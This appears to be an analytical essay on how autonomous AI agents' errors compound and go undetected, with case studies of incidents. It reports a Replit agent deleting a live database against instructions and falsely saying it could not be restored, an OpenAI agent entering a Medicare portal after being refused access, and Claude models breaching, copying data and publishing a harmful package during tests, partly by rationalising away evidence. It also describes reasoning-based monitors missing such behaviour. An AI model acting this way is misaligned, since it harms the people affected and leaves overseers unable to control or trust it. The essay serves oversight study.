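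This single-author paper relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also notes that an apparently rising rate may mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. In all these analyses, success falls as tasks get longer, but exactly how it falls is unknown. The uncertainty is greatest at high success rates, where operators most need an answer. Ord points out that two curves fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

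### Agents that correct themselves

An agent that notices its own mistakes can still finish a task correctly. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. With help from language models, they identified 1,403 errors and checked whether the agent later resolved each one unaided.

Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Newer models did better, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovering from 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only 18.7% of its faulty steps in customer-service and tool-use tests.

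In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These figures don't prove that recovery caused the success, since easy tasks probably make both more likely.

We can add self-correction to the earlier calculation by counting only the errors that the agent leaves uncorrected. For runs of 100 steps, with independent errors:

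| Share of errors the agent corrects | Correct runs at 99% per step | Correct runs at 98% per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 13% | 24 points |
| 19% | 44% | 19% | 25 points |
| 55% | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

An agent that corrects half its errors is much more useful than one that corrects none, but a decline in reliability spoils as many additional runs for the first agent as for the second. Self-correction protects against such a decline only when the agent catches nearly all its errors. It can also delay detection of the decline, as it did when Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults.

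Some corrections also come too late. An agent can delete text it typed into the wrong box, but it can't by itself take back money it sent to the wrong person. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved matching copies of an agent's context and working environment, so that after an error the agent could return to an earlier point and try again with what it had learned. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks. The method works in environments the operator controls, which don't include a customer's inbox or another company's bank account.

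### Copies that share their faults

If one of the insurer's 50 adjusters misreads a new regulation, about 2% of the team's claims are at risk. If the agent misreads it, every copy makes the same mistake, because they all have the same weights and instructions.

Shared faults don't by themselves increase the average number of errors, but they can increase the average cost by making errors happen all at once. Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of paying the wrong amount. If their errors are independent, about five agents pay the wrong amount. If they always err together, there is a 95% chance that none do and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The average is five in both cases, but a bank that can recall five payments in an afternoon may not be able to recall 100.

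Copies of a model are also poor at checking one another because they tend to make the same mistakes. A checker that is wrong on 5% of claims, independently of the claims model's errors, would approve about 25 of the model's 500 daily errors, while one that repeats half of the model's mistakes would approve 250.

Using a different company's model may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of answers, from 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

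Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades were too high for models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company.

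They also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every employer ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. If all 20 used one model that always gave the same ranking, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants would get no interviews.

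*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement among forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. This measure exaggerates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer "50%" to every question have a correlation of 1, because they make the same error each time. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

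These experiments compared different models, and copies of one model should share at least as many systematic errors as different models do. But copies that handle different claims, with some randomness in their answers, won't all make the same random error at the same time.

### Errors that enter shared records

When an agent writes a wrong fact into a database, other software may treat it as true. Suppose the insurer's agent records that an expert has inspected a damaged roof when nobody has. A second agent pays for the roof because the record lists an inspection. A third raises the premium, and the fraud monitor adds the claim to its examples of honest claims.

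Let q be the average number of further errors that each wrong entry causes, and suppose each of those also creates a wrong entry. One original error then grows to

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

errors if q is below 1. With q = 0.5 the total is two, and with q = 0.9 it is ten. If q is 1 or more, the errors keep multiplying until someone intervenes. In the harm formula this raises c, the cost of each original error.

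Wrong records can also lengthen both periods in the formula. A monitor that checks a payment against the false inspection entry will find that they match, so detection takes longer. After an engineer repairs the first agent, the others keep reading its old entries, so the fault causes new errors until someone cleans the database.

Sinha and colleagues tested a small part of this chain and found that models made more mistakes after a history of errors. But each model read what looked like its own answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how errors pass from one agent to another. Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to office work, agents that rewrote their own notes, and found that performance also fell as the agents kept building on what they had written.

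Reasoning models, however, were not affected by a wrong history. The researchers suggest this may be because the models did not look back at their earlier answers. An agent that has to know whether an inspection took place can't avoid the problem by ignoring the record. It must rely on the record or spend time checking it against another source, such as the expert's invoice.

### Advantages of agents over people

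Agents can also reduce harm by keeping a detailed log of every file they open and every payment they make, which few people do. After a fault, the insurer can search the logs for every affected claim. But logs mainly help once somebody knows what to look for, and privacy rules may limit who can read them.

An operator can also stop or repair every copy at once. If the agent misreads a regulation, one change to its instructions can reach every copy within minutes, whereas a manager of 50 human adjusters would have to find out which ones had misread it and retrain them. Central control even lets an operator act on a suspected fault. In September 2025, Anthropic undid a change on Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault on that model.

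In the insurer's case, cutting the repair time from three days to almost nothing lowers the number of extra errors from 2,100 to 1,200. The remaining 1,200 occur before anyone knows there is a fault, so a faster repair can't prevent them.

The most important objection is that people make mistakes too. The harm formula counts the errors that a fault *adds* to the agent's usual level, but someone deciding whether to use the agent has to compare its total errors with those of the people it replaces. Suppose adjusters working alone would get 8% of claims wrong, or 800 a day. The agent normally makes 500 errors a day, so it avoids 300. A fault that causes 2,100 extra errors cancels seven days of this benefit. If such a fault occurred twice a year, the agent would still cause far less harm than the adjusters, as long as its errors were about as harmful as theirs.

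An agent can be the better choice overall and still do more harm during an unnoticed fault than the same model would under careful review. An operator who looks only at the faults may reject a system that would have reduced the total number of errors.

### When the conclusion fails

When an AI agent acts without review, a fault does more harm only if the product of the terms in the harm formula increases. In the insurer's example, that product rises from 240 extra errors to 2,100, about ninefold. Several conditions can remove most or all of that difference.

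**Reviewers weren't catching errors.** If reviewers approve everything, they don't stop errors or supply labels. The agent then does no more harm than the same model did under their review, and the insurer saves the reviewers' wages.

The operator can replace the lost labels by having auditors check randomly chosen claims. If they check 383 a day instead of 100, they will probably detect the rise to 8% in about one day. The fault then causes 300 extra errors before detection instead of 1,200, and the audits take less than 4% of the work of reviewing all 10,000 claims.

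**Errors do less harm when actions are delayed or easy to undo.** If the insurer also holds every payment for a day, the alarm will usually come before the first day's wrong payments go out, though customers wait a day longer for their money. Actions that have to happen at once, such as blocking a stolen card, can't be held, but some of them are easy to reverse.

**Each error does little harm.** An agent that files documents in the wrong folder may make thousands of mistakes before they do as much harm as one wrong payment. This condition does not hold if other systems rely on the folders.

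**The agent is less prone to faults.** With the original audit of 100 claims, making faults smaller does not fully solve the problem, because a smaller fault can go undetected long enough to cause more errors in total. Fewer faults, or faults that end by themselves, would help more.

If reviewers share a bias with the model, as the auditors do in the overzealous district, they neither reverse nor record any of its errors. The district's customers are then no better protected with the reviewers than without them.

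## How long agents' errors have gone unnoticed

In the insurer's example, a rise in errors takes about four days to detect, because auditors check 100 claims a day. In documented cases the delay has ranged from minutes to more than half a year:

| Case | Error began | Who discovered it, and when | Error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, share trading | 1 August 2012, through a software defect dating from 2005 | Knight's staff, as the market opened | After about 45 minutes |
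| Zillow, house buying | Unclear, probably in 2021 | Zillow, by 2 November 2021 | Zillow paused purchases in mid-October 2021 |
| Replit, deleted database | July 2025 | The user, soon afterwards | At once (a single deletion) |
| Deloitte, report with faulty references | 4 July 2025 | Outside academics, by 22 August 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| Claude, one breach during a test | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August 2026 | When the run ended |
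| Claude, three breaches during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July 2026 | When the runs ended |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the US) | OpenAI, by 12 August 2026 | The same morning |

### Knight Capital

Two of these cases involve automated systems that predate language-model agents. Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets.

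Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old part of the program had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that part in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether the old part still worked. On 27 July 2012 Knight began installing new software on its eight servers, and a technician missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders activated the old part on that server, and it no longer had anything to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

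Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit and couldn't stop the orders, and they couldn't quickly tell where the holdings came from.

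Their first attempted repair made the fault worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, since undoing a recent change is usually sensible. But incoming orders still carried the setting that activated the old program, so all eight servers now ran it.

Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted shares, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. It later paid $12 million to settle with the SEC (2013). The SEC found that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the event.

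How long the error went unnoticed depends on which date counts as the start. The defect was in the code for seven years, the faulty installation was in place for up to five days, and the wrong orders went out for 45 minutes. The defect did no harm during the seven years because nothing activated it. A long delay does harm only while a system is acting on the fault, or if the fault leaves something exposed.

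### Zillow

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to resell them. The business depended on forecasting each house's sale price several months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Its inventory grew from 3,142 houses to 9,790, and GeekWire cited reports that most of the houses Zillow had bought were now worth less than it had paid.

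Zillow could check each forecast only against the eventual sale price, so its labels arrived late, like those of an insurer that waits for claims to close. It was also buying about three houses for every one it sold, so for each old forecast it could check, it was spending money on about three new ones.

In mid-October Zillow paused its purchases and blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the houses. Two weeks later it closed the business and blamed its inability to forecast prices, Fortune (2021) reported. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the quarter, a figure based partly on forecasts. The houses sold for more than Zillow expected, and the write-downs for the second half of the year came to $405 million, $160 million less than the middle of its estimated range, according to GeekWire. The business still lost $881 million in 2021. Zillow could reverse its purchases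 by reselling the houses, but often only at a loss.

Observers disagree about how much the pricing model was to blame. *Zillow's home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*, a news article from the week after the closure, presents the loss as a lesson about AI in a changing market. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) blamed the company's struggle to understand the pandemic housing market. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow also cited the amount of capital the business needed.

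The model's forecasts may have been too high that summer, but Zillow also chose to triple its stock of houses in one quarter, which multiplied the cost of each percentage point of error. The company's chief executive, Rich Barton, wrote that results had swung in both directions by more than Zillow predicted. This suggests that, besides any tendency to overpay, Zillow underestimated how uncertain its forecasts were.

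### Replit

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He wrote on the social network X that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies, after he had told it to make no further changes. He noticed soon afterwards, but fast detection doesn't reduce the damage when a single action can do all of it.

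Lemkin restored the data from a stored earlier version using Replit's rollback function, although the agent had told him he could not. If he had believed the agent, the loss would have been permanent.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, that had the task of researching public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had refused it access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the government released in November. It took 88 days from the breach until the agency responsible, Services Australia, closed the portal:

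| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach internally (by 12 August) | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia (10 September) | 29 days or more |
| The agency's security staff see the email (11 September) | about 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline (15 September) | 4 days |

OpenAI took at most 54 days to detect the breach, and the agency learned of it after 84. About a third of those 84 days passed after OpenAI knew. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI had sent that email to an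 inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until 19 September.

The harm formula fits this case poorly, because the agent finished using the portal in one morning and made no further errors there. The delay instead did harm by leaving the weakness open for another 88 days to anyone else who found it.

The direct harm seems to have been small, because the agent obtained little that was sensitive. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The response cost much more. Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents.

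The government's own systems never raised an alarm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government later accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a deadline for companies to report such breaches (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* summarises them). Such a deadline could shorten the 29 days OpenAI took to send its email, but it would probably do little about the 54 days before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet found the breach.

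### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026). After learning of it, OpenAI searched its records of past runs for other misbehaviour and found the Medicare breach.

OpenAI's disclosure of that attack on 21 July also prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, had been testing Claude's hacking skills against simulated targets. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six runs, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs was in April.

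Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and had found the three incidents by 24 July. The evidence had been in its files for about three months. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. The company acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic describes the search as proactive. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The two views are compatible, since Anthropic searched without being forced to, but did so two days after a competitor's disclosure. If the competitor had disclosed later, Anthropic might well have searched later too.

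The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR to review. It had gone unnoticed for six to eight months, about twice as long as the others. In its follow-up, Anthropic describes a much wider search of 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

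Some of the damage was irreversible. Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. The library's security software removed the program after about an hour, which protected later users but didn't alert Anthropic to what its model was doing.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, new automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos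 5 incident because they too relied on that reasoning, which described the targets as simulated. Other new monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour, though only Anthropic has tested them.

### Small errors in ordinary work

The agent incidents above are all dramatic. Documented cases of an agent repeating a small error in office work for weeks are hard to find. The closest are the Claude quality faults of 2025 and 2026, some of which affected a coding agent for weeks while its users complained.

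In another case, which involved no agent, the consultancy Deloitte used generative AI in a $440,000 report for the Australian government, dated 4 July 2025. Academics outside the government found a misattributed legal quotation and made-up references, which anyone with a library catalogue could have checked on the first day. Deloitte replaced the report on 26 September and agreed to a partial refund (Willison, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *General public of Australia* page dates the incident 22 August, seven weeks after the original report.

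An agent's mistakes are often harder to check. Suppose the insurer's agent overpays 1% of its 10,000 daily claims by $20 each. The bank records match the agent's own, few customers complain about receiving too much, and no single overpayment is large enough to attract attention. The error costs $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year.

### Which cases involve drift

Of these cases, only Zillow's is likely to involve model drift. House prices stopped following the pattern that the company's forecasts relied on, which is concept drift. The figures don't separate the effect of this drift from the effect of the decision to buy so many houses.

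Knight's software contained no learned model, but its failure shows the cost of running a fast system with weak controls. Replit's agent departed from an instruction during a long session, which fits the definition of agent drift. However, a single deletion can't show whether the agent's behaviour had changed over time, because it might have made the same mistake in the first hour.

The Medicare and Anthropic cases show the harm of discovering errors late, but there is no evidence of drift in either. Anthropic's test environment was misconfigured from the start of the affected tests. The models' tendency to explain away evidence could be a learned bias, since it consistently favoured continuing the task. Anthropic looked for the source of this tendency in the models' training and found no single cause.

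### Errors that incident records leave out

These cases show that serious errors by agents can go unnoticed for months, even at two leading AI companies that keep detailed logs. We can't infer from them how long a typical error lasts, because no record includes the errors that nobody has noticed.

Records of known incidents can understate how long agents' faults last, because they leave out faults nobody has noticed. Suppose 100 companies each had an agent that developed a fault a year ago. People noticed 40 of the faults within a week and another 30 after three months, and the other 30 are still unnoticed. A complete record of known incidents would contain 70 faults, most of which lasted less than a week, even though most of the 100 faults lasted at least three months. Agents are also new, so a fault that takes five years to discover can't be in the record yet.

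Companies don't publish everything they notice. OpenAI confirmed that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but the public knows the details of far fewer incidents. Journalists are also more likely to report a breached government website than a long series of small overpayments.

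When incidents are reported depends on when people look for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both searched old records after the Hugging Face attack, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions. A chart of reported incidents would show a jump in the summer of 2026, although some of the errors were months old. Incident databases can make this worse by dating an incident to a news story about it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, gives the date 1 September for events that took place between April and July. An analyst who used that as the starting date would calculate a negative detection delay.

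Even a company's search of its own records doesn't give a general failure rate. Anthropic's first search found six runs with breaches among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Counting the fourth incident, the wider search found seven among 481 million records, or about one in 69 million. The rates differ because the first search covered security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, while the second added many kinds of training and testing unrelated to hacking. Neither rate applies to customers' agents, because the models in these tests were told to break into a system and ran without their usual safeguards.

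Estimating how often agents make unnoticed errors would require drawing ordinary runs at random and comparing each one with what actually happened, as the insurer's auditors do with claims. Anthropic's wider search was very large, but it looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have found an agent that paid the wrong amount.
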